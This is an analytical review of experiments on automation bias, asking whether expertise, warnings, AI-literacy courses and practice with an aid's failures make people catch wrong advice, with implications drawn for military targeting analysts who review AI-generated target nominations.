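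Well-founded self-confidence also helps. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced mammogram readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own grading at two, so following the machine was sensible. Veterans have better reason to trust their own judgment. But confidence can also exceed ability. The trained clinicians in the autism study were equally confident whether the software had guided them correctly or misled them, and they were right in only 13 of 22 cases.

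A radiologist can learn from a biopsy whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and after enough biopsies has some idea of when to trust a first impression. Targeting analysts rarely get such feedback, so fifteen years in the job may make them confident without the corrections that would justify it. General knowledge of AI doesn't make up for this. In a trial that Sánchez cites, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice.

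Independent judgment and confidence help little when the evidence is hard to check. The experts did best when the error was easy to see, such as a loop in a blood vessel, an absurd dose or a risk estimate that contradicted the written findings. They did worse when they had to grade a mammogram or estimate by eye a proportion they had no time to count. The same is probably true of targeting analysts. A veteran imagery analyst may see at once that a supposed rocket store has no earth banks or guards, but has no special ability to tell whether a phone signal came from a soldier or a lorry driver. If the target nomination rests on that signal, expertise in imagery will offer little protection.

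These experiments also don't test whether experience makes people less likely to approve a file without opening it, because the researchers put each case in front of the participants and required an answer. The aneurysm study gives some reason to doubt that it does. With the AI, the neuroradiologists spent 23% less time on each scan, close to the residents' 28% reduction. The neuroradiologists made no more mistakes on the false alarms, but the study was not designed to test what happens when the program misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers were not worried about missed aneurysms and assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to miss very few.

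### Are experts more careful with their own work?

Most experiments on automation bias may exaggerate the problem, because they use people with little reason to care about the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche sorted 13 studies by whether they found the bias. Five that found it recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise on tasks outside their jobs. Of the studies in which experts did a task from their own work, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none.

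This is the best argument that working analysts would do better than laboratory results imply. They know the subject, and they know that somebody may die if they are wrong. But the survey compares studies that differ in many ways besides the participants, and it is inconsistent, counting nine studies that found the bias and then describing ten. The mammogram experiment is also a strong counterexample, since even veteran radiologists got most of the misleading cases wrong. Still, no patient's treatment depended on their answers, and they might have been more careful if it had.

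The survey also gives a reason to expect more reliance in targeting than in much of medicine. Ziadeh and Knoche find that people rely on AI most when predicting something from incomplete data. They contrast this with diagnosis, where most of the relevant facts are available, and propose a further category for judgments about the present made without crucial information. Deciding what a warehouse contains from lorry traffic and a phone signal belongs in that category, because the analyst is judging a present fact but usually has no confirmatory test like the biopsy a doctor can order for a suspected tumour.

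## Does teaching people that machines err make them check more?

An armed force can tell its analysts in an afternoon that the software makes mistakes, whereas giving them more experience takes much longer. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

On training, that conclusion seems to rest mainly on two experiments described earlier. In one, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a short lesson about the bias. The other was the parallel NASA simulation with two-pilot crews. People kept making errors in both, so "cannot be prevented" is fair. But Skitka and colleagues reported that the lesson reduced commission errors, so it would be wrong, though easy, to read the phrase as "cannot be reduced".

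Skitka found that students who had the lesson and an order to verify every instruction followed reliably fewer false instructions than students who had only the order. Explaining the error therefore seems to have helped beyond any effect of the order.

### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

A longer course might do better than a few minutes of explanation. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. It is probably the same course as in the trial mentioned in Sánchez's review, so this study and that trial should not count as separate evidence.

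The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of them received the suggestions unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points, and the true figure probably lies between 8 and 20. Doctors given sound advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those given flawed advice did so in 76.1%.

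These averages probably understate the harm, because the flawed group also received sound advice on three cases. If the doctors in that group did as well on those three as the other group did, they were right on only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Including doctors who never consulted ChatGPT also shrinks the measured effect, because the errors could not mislead them.

The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the course halved the damage. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost 7, it did harm. To find out, the researchers would have needed untrained doctors as well, some given sound advice and some given flawed advice. The trial does show that people can be misled by AI even after a substantial course on it, when they are free to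 ignore it and have more than twelve minutes per case. A command should not assume that an analyst with a certificate in AI literacy will reliably catch the AI's errors.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also had no comparison group that wasn't taught about AI. In the study, 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot improved the rankings of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups reported more influence from the chatbot than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but seemed unable to tell whether the change was for the better.

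### Warnings on the screen

Better evidence comes from experiments in which some people get the warning and others do not. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three. Participants judged whether images of invented tissue samples showed a fictional disease, which depended only on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A label above each image gave a simulated AI system's recommendation. The system was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, all of the same type, in which 60% of the cells were one particular colour and 40% were the other.

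In the first experiment, the researchers told some university students that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. In the other two experiments, they recruited people online and showed some of them a general message that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

| Message before the task | Errors when the AI was wrong | Same, with AI but no warning | Same, without AI |
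|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 29% | not tested |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 30% | not tested |
| Experiment 3: same general warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first two experiments, the warned participants made roughly half as many errors on the misleading samples. They did about as well as the others on samples where the AI was right, so they had not simply become more suspicious of everything. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error over the accuracy rate, but their evidence for this is weak because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be chance.

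In the third experiment, the same message as in the second had almost no benefit while the AI was on. Pooling the two experiments gives an error rate of about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so the message may well have a modest effect. People working alone did much better, making errors on only 4% of the samples that misled the AI's users. Across all 60 samples, including those on which the AI was helpful, people working alone made about two errors each, while people with the AI made nearly four, whether or not they had seen the warning.

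That comparison is harsher than most real ones would be, because people hardly needed help with this task. Alone, they were right on about 97% of the samples, while the AI alone was right on 83%. A command, by contrast, buys targeting software because analysts can't search all the imagery themselves. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a warning is enough, since the warned participants could see the correct answer on the screen and would usually have found it without the AI.

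Ignorance does not explain their errors, because more than 80% of the people who used the AI in the third experiment said afterwards that they had noticed it making mistakes. On average, the warned group put its error rate at 20% and the unwarned group at 19%, both close to the true figure of 17%. People would have found out that the AI made mistakes without the warning. Similarly, some pilots knew that a fire message alone was not enough and still shut down the engine.

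The warning may have been more useful after the AI was gone. In the last part of each experiment, everyone classified samples without it. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning got 24% of the formerly misleading samples wrong. The error rate was 15% for those who had seen the warning and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Some people had evidently learned to repeat the AI's mistake. A second analyst who is shown the imagery without the software's label may therefore make the same error as the software if they have spent months working with it.

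All of this took place within about 15 minutes, and the participants had no medical training and could not harm anyone. Vicente and Matute also note that warnings have often failed before. In a 2023 experiment by Vered and others, participants learned about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error but still followed its wrong advice.

### Students who rejected more good advice

A small trial with final-year school students in Estonia suggests that warnings can also do harm. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 19 students a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. Another 17 read only a general introduction. Both groups then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT solution that they could accept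 or reject. Four of the solutions were wrong.

| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right solutions rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The fall in wrong solutions accepted could be chance. With so few students, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. The increase in right solutions rejected is less likely to be chance. On d′, a measure of how well people tell right from wrong, students who had only the introduction scored about 0.7 and those who had the lesson scored about 0.4. A larger trial might not find the same drop, but there is no sign that the lesson made students better at judging ChatGPT's answers.

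The lesson also did not seem to make students check more, judging by their decision times. Students who had the lesson took an average of 1.56 minutes to decide whether to accept a solution, compared with 1.64 minutes for the others. Taking longer did not always mean deciding better, because students who spent more time on solutions rejected more of them, whether the solutions were right or wrong.

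Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply put students off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should also have made them accept fewer wrong solutions. But the students did accept fewer wrong solutions, by seven points, which is compatible with a general aversion in a trial this small. Puppart and Aru also suggest that the students may already have known about ChatGPT's limitations. Those who had the lesson reported learning more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not reliably more about its limits.

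The students rejected a wrong solution 69 times but went on to find the correct answer in only 22 of those cases. Targeting analysts are in a better position, because stopping a bad nomination is a success even if they never find out what the building is. However, the researchers excluded five participants who had skimmed the lesson in under 30 seconds. Most compulsory briefings include people who pay as little attention, and real organisations still have to rely on them.

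Longer and more practical teaching had better results in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a suggested question to a chatbot would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the question. Two days later they used a chatbot for science problems. The researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot for each problem, and half of these questions left out important information.

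Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor questions, while other pupils accepted 66.7%. They accepted nearly as many of the good questions (74.4% against 79.2%). They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. After accepting a poor question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. This is some of the clearest evidence that teaching can make people check more.

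The workshop study is not conclusive, because the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The difference between the effects on poor and good questions could also be due to chance, and spotting an incomplete question is not the same as spotting a wrong recommendation. But the pupils did better than the Estonian students, perhaps because they had practised judging a chatbot's answers instead of only reading about its mistakes.

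### Trusting less and discriminating better

Researchers often describe the goal of such teaching as trust calibration, which Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define as matching people's trust to what the system can do. On this view, over-reliance and under-reliance are opposite kinds of miscalibration. But trust can be at the right level overall and still not help an analyst decide about a particular case. Suppose an analyst knows that exactly 5% of nominations are wrong and rejects 5% of them at random. Out of 1,000 nominations, the analyst would reject 50, of which only two or three would be wrong.

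A general warning that the software makes mistakes gives analysts no information about the case in front of them. The warning is equally true whether the software has wrongly nominated a wholesaler's warehouse or correctly nominated a rocket store.

One response is to demand a more convincing file before approving any nomination. The analyst then becomes more like Analyst B in the earlier example, stopping more bad nominations but also rejecting more good ones. Discrimination does not improve, because the analyst is judging the same files by the same signs and has only raised the threshold for approval.

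The other response is to look for more evidence, for example by opening the source imagery. This can improve discrimination, because a photograph of food crates lowers confidence in the wholesaler nomination but not in the nomination of the real rocket store. It also takes time, which may explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. Vicente and Matute's participants could check a recommendation by glancing at the sample below it, so any extra caution could improve their decisions with almost no effort. The Estonian students could check a solution only by working through the puzzle. They spent no more time on it than the others, and they doubted right and wrong solutions alike. Romeo and Conti cite a similar conclusion from Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, that people are more likely to trust a system too much when it is harder to verify that it is working correctly.

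For targeting, this means that the same briefing could help with some nominations and do harm with others. If imagery on file shows what the building is, a reminder to look at it may help. If the case rests on a phone signal and there is nothing else to consult, or if the analyst has no time to open the other evidence, the reminder can only make the analyst more reluctant. A command that wants a warning to improve discrimination therefore also has to provide time and independent evidence.

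An evaluator who tests a briefing by slipping false nominations into the queue would also have to count the good nominations that analysts reject. Analysts would catch more of the false ones whether the briefing had led them to check more carefully or just to reject more nominations overall.

### Telling people where the machine fails

A warning can help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice if it identifies which cases to doubt. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. People can use that to separate cases that are familiar to the AI from unfamiliar ones. Vicente and Matute's simulated AI had an even simpler weakness, failing on only one type of sample, but none of their warnings mentioned it.

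Analysts who know which errors the software tends to make could find many more of them in the same time. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 nominations involve refrigerated lorries, which the software tends to misclassify as missile transporters, and that 30 of the 50 wrong nominations are among them. If a proper check takes ten minutes and always finds the fault, an analyst who checks those 100 will find 30 errors in about 17 hours. An analyst who has heard only that the software is fallible, and checks 100 nominations at random, will find about five in the same time.

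But somebody has to know about the problem with lorries before analysts can be advised about it. Developers can find some weaknesses in testing, but a new theatre of war may bring others, and analysts rarely learn afterwards which nominations were wrong. A software update could also make the advice out of date. And if analysts come to believe that lorries are the only problem, they might look less carefully than before for the remaining 20 errors.

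Software could also indicate which cases to doubt as they come up. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) designed a trial of this approach with 72 AI-trained doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial's sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a prompt that combines the AI's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. It aims to get doctors to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation, which a general warning cannot do. In targeting, such a signal would be useful only to the extent that it identified wrong nominations. If the colour came from the same software as the nomination, it would not be independent evidence, and a wrong nomination marked green might get even less checking than one with no colour.

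## Does meeting the machine's failures in training help?

In failure-exposure training, learners have to deal with the machine's errors themselves, not just hear a warning about them. Much of the evidence comes from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. In its experiments, the group told all participants that the machine could fail but let only some of them see it fail, so the results show what exposure adds to a warning.

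### A spacecraft with an automated fault-finder

Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which had five parts controlling such things as oxygen, pressure and temperature. The system normally ran by itself, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The repair took 60 seconds and worked only if the diagnosis was right. Participants also had to record a reading every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, so they always had something else to do.

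Participants could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the previous four minutes. Each of these stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the computer recorded everything they opened. The researchers used this record to calculate a verification score, the share of readings relevant to the diagnosis that the participant opened before ordering the repair. If five readings were relevant to a supposed leak and the participant opened three, the score would be 0.6. Unlike a count of errors, the score can reveal complacency even when the aid is right.

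### False diagnoses and missed alarms

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey presented the first experiment in 2006 and appear to have published it in full in 2008. Some of the 24 participants saw false diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that 21% of the participants, about five people, followed a false diagnosis in the test. That is too few to tell whether the training prevented errors. Even if four of the five had seen no false diagnoses in training, the split could easily have been due to chance.

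People who had met false diagnoses in training looked at the readings no more often than the others while the aid was silent. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, exposed people to missed alarms instead, to see whether they would learn a different habit.

Twenty-four engineering students took part in the experiment, and one was excluded for not following instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand, and practised with the aid on another day. For half of them, the aid failed to detect two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter gave feedback after each practice run so that nobody overlooked these failures. For the other half, the aid handled all ten correctly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and then missed the tenth.

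Of the students who had only heard that failures occur, 80% did not notice this first miss before the readings were far out of range, compared with 18.2% of those who had met missed alarms in practice. These percentages correspond to eight of ten students and two of eleven, which leaves two of the 23 unaccounted for. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few students its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percentage points. By comparison, the short lesson that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave their students had no effect on omission errors.

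The advantage had almost disappeared by the second miss, which 18.2% of the exposed students and 22.2% of the others overlooked. The others had evidently learned from the first real miss what the exposed students had learned during training. The training therefore helped by letting students see the machine fail for the first time when it could do no harm.

That benefit could be larger in targeting. The students found out about the first miss because the cabin's readings soon went badly wrong. An analyst who overlooks a clinic that the software did not flag may never hear about it, and so could keep making a mistake that most of the students made only once.

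It is less clear how the training worked. In the two minutes before each fault, the exposed students opened about a third more readings than the others (19.1 clicks a minute against 14.4). But the students who noticed the first miss had not been measurably more watchful beforehand than those who overlooked it. Bahner and colleagues do not report how students performed on the two side tasks, so we can't tell whether the extra checking made them worse at those tasks.

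### Why one drill is not enough

Students who had practised with missed alarms did not become more careful about diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings.

| Failure met in training | Checked the aid's diagnoses more | Looked more while the aid was silent |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses | Yes | No |
| Missed alarms | No | Yes |

At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and about 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The similar rates are limited evidence that missed-alarm training does nothing for false diagnoses, because by then both groups had met two missed alarms in the test itself. The scores from the first nine faults are a fairer comparison. The 74% is still discouraging, because all of these students had recently seen the aid fail.

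Bahner and colleagues consider it a sign of appropriate trust that people distinguish between an aid's functions. An alarm that misses faults may still come with good diagnoses. They acknowledge that their result conflicts with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust spread from one function of a system to others. A later experiment with 45 people is consistent with their result. A week after training, people who had practised with missed alarms were very prone to accept a false diagnosis.

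An analyst who has practised with false nominations might therefore check the software's labels more but still not look for an unflagged clinic. Practice with unflagged clinics might lead the analyst to look for them but not to check the labels more, so a course would need to include both types of failure. The experiments don't show how widely the lesson applies within each type, such as whether an analyst who has seen software mistake refrigerated lorries for missile transporters would also be more careful about its labels for buildings.

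The result on missed alarms probably applies less well to targeting than the one on false diagnoses. The students could look for unreported faults in a small set of readings on one screen, while an analyst looking for what the software has missed may have to search a whole town.

### Does exposure stop people from following false advice?

An experiment with 88 engineering students, first reported briefly in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), provides better evidence on this. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was false. The aid then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a false one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed this last diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

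| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 followed it |
| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 followed it |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the students who had the shorter run of correct diagnoses. The numbers are too small to show that the protection fades, and the students who had seen the aid fail kept checking carefully even as their trust in it recovered. But the experiment provides little evidence that a single staged error will protect people after a long run of good advice, which is what analysts would normally get from reliable software.

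Students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. These figures are not directly comparable with the 60% in the missed-alarm experiment, because here the researchers counted only readings that were indispensable for confirming a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that compared three versions of the aid, Manzey and colleagues found that students were becoming more efficient: they gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening more than 90% of the essential ones. Similarly, an analyst who opens fewer files per nomination than a year ago has not necessarily become complacent.

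Two years after Manzey co-wrote the pessimistic review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, he and his colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. In this experiment it seems to have reduced errors but not eliminated them.

### Looking without noticing

Some students opened every reading they needed to see that a diagnosis was false, and followed it anyway.

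| Experiment | Students who followed the false diagnosis | Of these, had opened all the evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms in training | 17 of 23 | about a fifth |
| Comparison of three versions of the aid | 18 | 11 |
| Early false diagnosis | 11 of 88 | 5 |

In the missed-alarm experiment, the main problem was still incomplete checking. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. In the comparison of three aids, however, most of the students who erred had checked everything necessary.

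Manzey and colleagues found evidence that these students failed to take in what was on the screen, rather than seeing the contradiction and deciding to believe the aid. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who opened the same readings but missed the error spent no longer than usual.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Five students had opened all the readings and still made the wrong decision. Only one of them could report the contradictory evidence correctly, and he could give no clear reason for ignoring it. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower. The fifth could not recall how two of the readings compared,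 although he had opened both.

The three students' answers resemble the "phantom memory" of the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. Nobody could tell whether the pilots had looked, but the computer's record shows that the students had the correct figure in front of them. Given their answers and the timing evidence, it seems more likely that they never took the figure in, though they could have read it properly and misremembered it moments later.

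This adds to Skitka's conclusion that people who follow false instructions mostly have not looked. Her students had only a brief introduction to their task, while the Berlin students had hours of practice and were told to check every diagnosis. More of the Berlin students therefore looked, and looking without paying attention accounted for a larger share of the remaining errors. A command that trains its analysts to open the imagery for every nomination might see the same change.

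Asking analysts what the evidence showed would test their checking better than a log of opened files. Among the 77 students who correctly rejected the last diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. Such a question could expose an analyst who opened a picture of rows of buses and still recorded a missile unit's vehicle park. None of these experiments tested whether having to answer such questions regularly would make people more attentive. Exposure to failures may not itself help much with inattentive checking. Only two of the students who had met an early failure went on to err, too few to tell whether exposure had made people look more attentively or just more often.

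### Which failures do the most damage?

An instructor with limited time would want to rehearse the most harmful failures. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of failure in another process-control simulation. Participants used an aid that was always right until, without warning, it gave either no advice or wrong advice. While the aid worked, it made them faster and more accurate. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed them down. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids show when their advice is less certain.

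This suggests that training should give false nominations priority over gaps in the software's advice, although it was not a test of training. It is weaker evidence about silent failures. People who expect advice and get none may realise they must work out the answer themselves, but an alarm that fails to sound gives them no such cue. In the missed-alarm experiment, 80% of the students without exposure overlooked the first miss, which is no better than the 74% of all students who followed the false diagnosis. An unflagged clinic is more like the silent alarm than like advice that disappears from the screen.

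### How much can these students tell us about analysts?

The three Berlin experiments on exposure had 24, 24 and 88 participants. Largely the same researchers ran all three, using the same simulated spacecraft. In the missed-alarm experiment and the one with 88 participants, everyone was an engineering student new to the task. Manzey and colleagues think engineering students are reasonably similar to control-room operators, but they acknowledge that people's habits with automation develop over months or years in real work, while experimenters have to reproduce them in a few hours. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these experiments with working professionals.

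A veteran analyst might gain more than a student from seeing the software fail in training, because someone who knows what a rocket store looks like can see why the software went wrong. But a veteran may also have accepted hundreds of good nominations, and two staged failures could seem unimportant next to that record. The experiments provide no evidence either way, because none of the students had an established routine to change.

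Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so exposure could have made them more suspicious in general, like Analyst B in the earlier example. There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. Exposed students opened more of the evidence, which general suspicion alone would not require, and in the 88-student experiment they took no longer to decide. The readings also showed conclusively whether a diagnosis was correct, so a suspicious student who checked a correct one would normally have found that it was correct, though analysts will often have less conclusive evidence.

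### Debugging an AI as training

A test with modern AI shows what can happen when people have no such evidence. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented by people who had never stayed there. The workers first judged each review without help. They could then change their answer after seeing an AI system's verdict and the highlighted words that had influenced it. The AI was right on 80% of the reviews.

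Between two sets of ten reviews, three of the four groups practised "debugging" the AI on eight more. They decided whether its verdict was correct, adjusted the highlighting where it seemed misleading, and received feedback after each review. The researchers chose these eight so that the AI was wrong on half. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

He and colleagues expected debugging to teach people when to rely on the AI, but the results went the other way.

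| Groups that practised debugging | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

There was no sign in this study that debugging helped. After practising, people accepted less of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes, and they were no better at resisting advice that would have misled them. Accuracy fell, and this was the only statistically reliable change. Debugging may not have caused it, because changes in reliance did not differ reliably between the four groups, one of which did no debugging. The study took participants 51 minutes on average instead of the expected 30, so some of them may have been tired.

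One likely reason is that these workers already relied too little on the AI. It was right on eight reviews out of ten, but they guessed fewer than six. Even with its help, they were right only about 64% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting every verdict. The debugging exercise then showed them an AI that failed half the time. The Berlin students, by contrast, had relied on their system too much. Showing people a system's failures can correct excessive trust, but people who already trust it too little need to see it succeed. A command would have to find out whether its analysts trust a system too much or too little before choosing their training, and the answer could differ between a recruit and a veteran, or between two systems used in the same headquarters.

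The workers also had no way to check a verdict except by rereading the review, whereas a student in Berlin could open a gas-flow reading that settled the matter. The exercise gave the workers a reason to doubt a verdict but no way to resolve that doubt, much as a general warning would for an analyst reviewing a nomination that rests on a phone signal.

He and colleagues also suspect that first impressions matter. In the group that saw the AI's worst mistakes at the start of the exercise, the share of helpful corrections that people accepted fell from 43% to 29%. They advise trainers not to open with a system's weaknesses. The advice is sensible but tentative, because the order of the examples made no reliable difference to the results.

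*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether teaching people the pattern of a large language model's failures would help them anticipate when it would get a question wrong. People became better at this in ten subject areas and worse in four. Teaching an analyst about the targeting software's weaknesses could likewise make them more careful with vehicles but cautious in the wrong cases with buildings, and an average across all nominations would hide the difference.

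Practising with an AI that was not deliberately made to fail may also help. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment in which novices learned to diagnose cancer. Those who had AI assistance during training judged its recommendations more critically afterwards and departed less often from correct ones. Novices who had the AI in both training and the later task were the most accurate, approaching the level of experienced radiologists. When novices had it in only one of the two, a smaller share of their cancer diagnoses were false alarms, but they also missed more real cancers. The experiment did not isolate the effect of seeing the AI fail, so the benefit may have come from learning more about cancer.

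The students in the Berlin experiments and the hotel-review workers could learn from failures during practice because someone had the right answers and gave them feedback. Targeting instructors would need nominations that they already knew to be right or wrong. Past operations may supply few of these, since assessments after a strike rarely establish whether the nomination was correct. Instructors could make up false nominations instead, but they would tend to choose mistakes that people find easy to imagine. If the protection from training is as specific as the Berlin experiments suggest, analysts could do well on those and still accept the errors that the software actually makes.

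## What have tests on military personnel shown?

Researchers have rarely tested military personnel for automation bias, and nobody appears to have published an experiment with working targeting analysts. The closest evidence comes from officer cadets in the United States and Australia and from Israeli military personnel. Their results at first seem more reassuring than those from pilots and doctors.

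### Civilians choosing targets against the clock

The first laboratory studies of targeting tested civilians. In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman used a "sensor-to-shooter" simulation, in which people match enemy units with the weapons that should attack them. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues gave this kind of task to 100 people aged 18 to 28 (*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, 2012). A map showed three enemy units, several friendly ones and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the artillery unit to engage it, using rules about distance that the researchers had developed with military experts.

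A computer aid recommended a pairing, and one click on an "Information" button showed the distances needed to check it. In the main test, the aid was wrong on 40 of 200 decisions, making it 80% accurate. Participants were right about 83% of the time without the aid and 89% with it. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since everyone made the unaided decisions first.

Wrong advice still made participants less accurate. In an earlier block, in which the aid never failed, they were right 94% of the time. If they did equally well in the main test when the aid was right, they must have been right only about 68% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 83% without the aid.

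The researchers chose participants to compare two variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. Those with one variant checked the aid more often and were more accurate when the aid was wrong. Links between single genes and behaviour often fail to hold up in later studies, so the gene is a poor basis for choosing analysts. The link between checking and accuracy is more believable, because the Berlin students who rejected a false diagnosis had also opened more of the evidence.

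The task resembles only part of targeting. Participants knew which units were the enemy's, and they had rules that always gave a correct answer. An analyst who has to find out whether a warehouse holds rockets or food has no such rules.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The public group came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and was limited to people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

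Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, some of them partly hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

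The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Received right advice and did not switch | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

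On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The lower pair of percentages makes both groups look more resistant than they were, because the 516 rounds appear to include every easier round in which a cadet received AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds in total and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which comes to about 519 easier rounds with advice.

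The rate at which people follow wrong advice should be calculated only from rounds where the advice was wrong. If half of the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 20 of about 258 such rounds (7.8%) and the public in 143 of about 796 (18.0%). These figures are close to the researchers' adjusted ones, which also use only rounds with wrong advice and allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The adjusted rate for cadets, 8.3%, is therefore the relevant figure for a commander who wants to know how often they follow wrong advice, though the true rate for cadets like these could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

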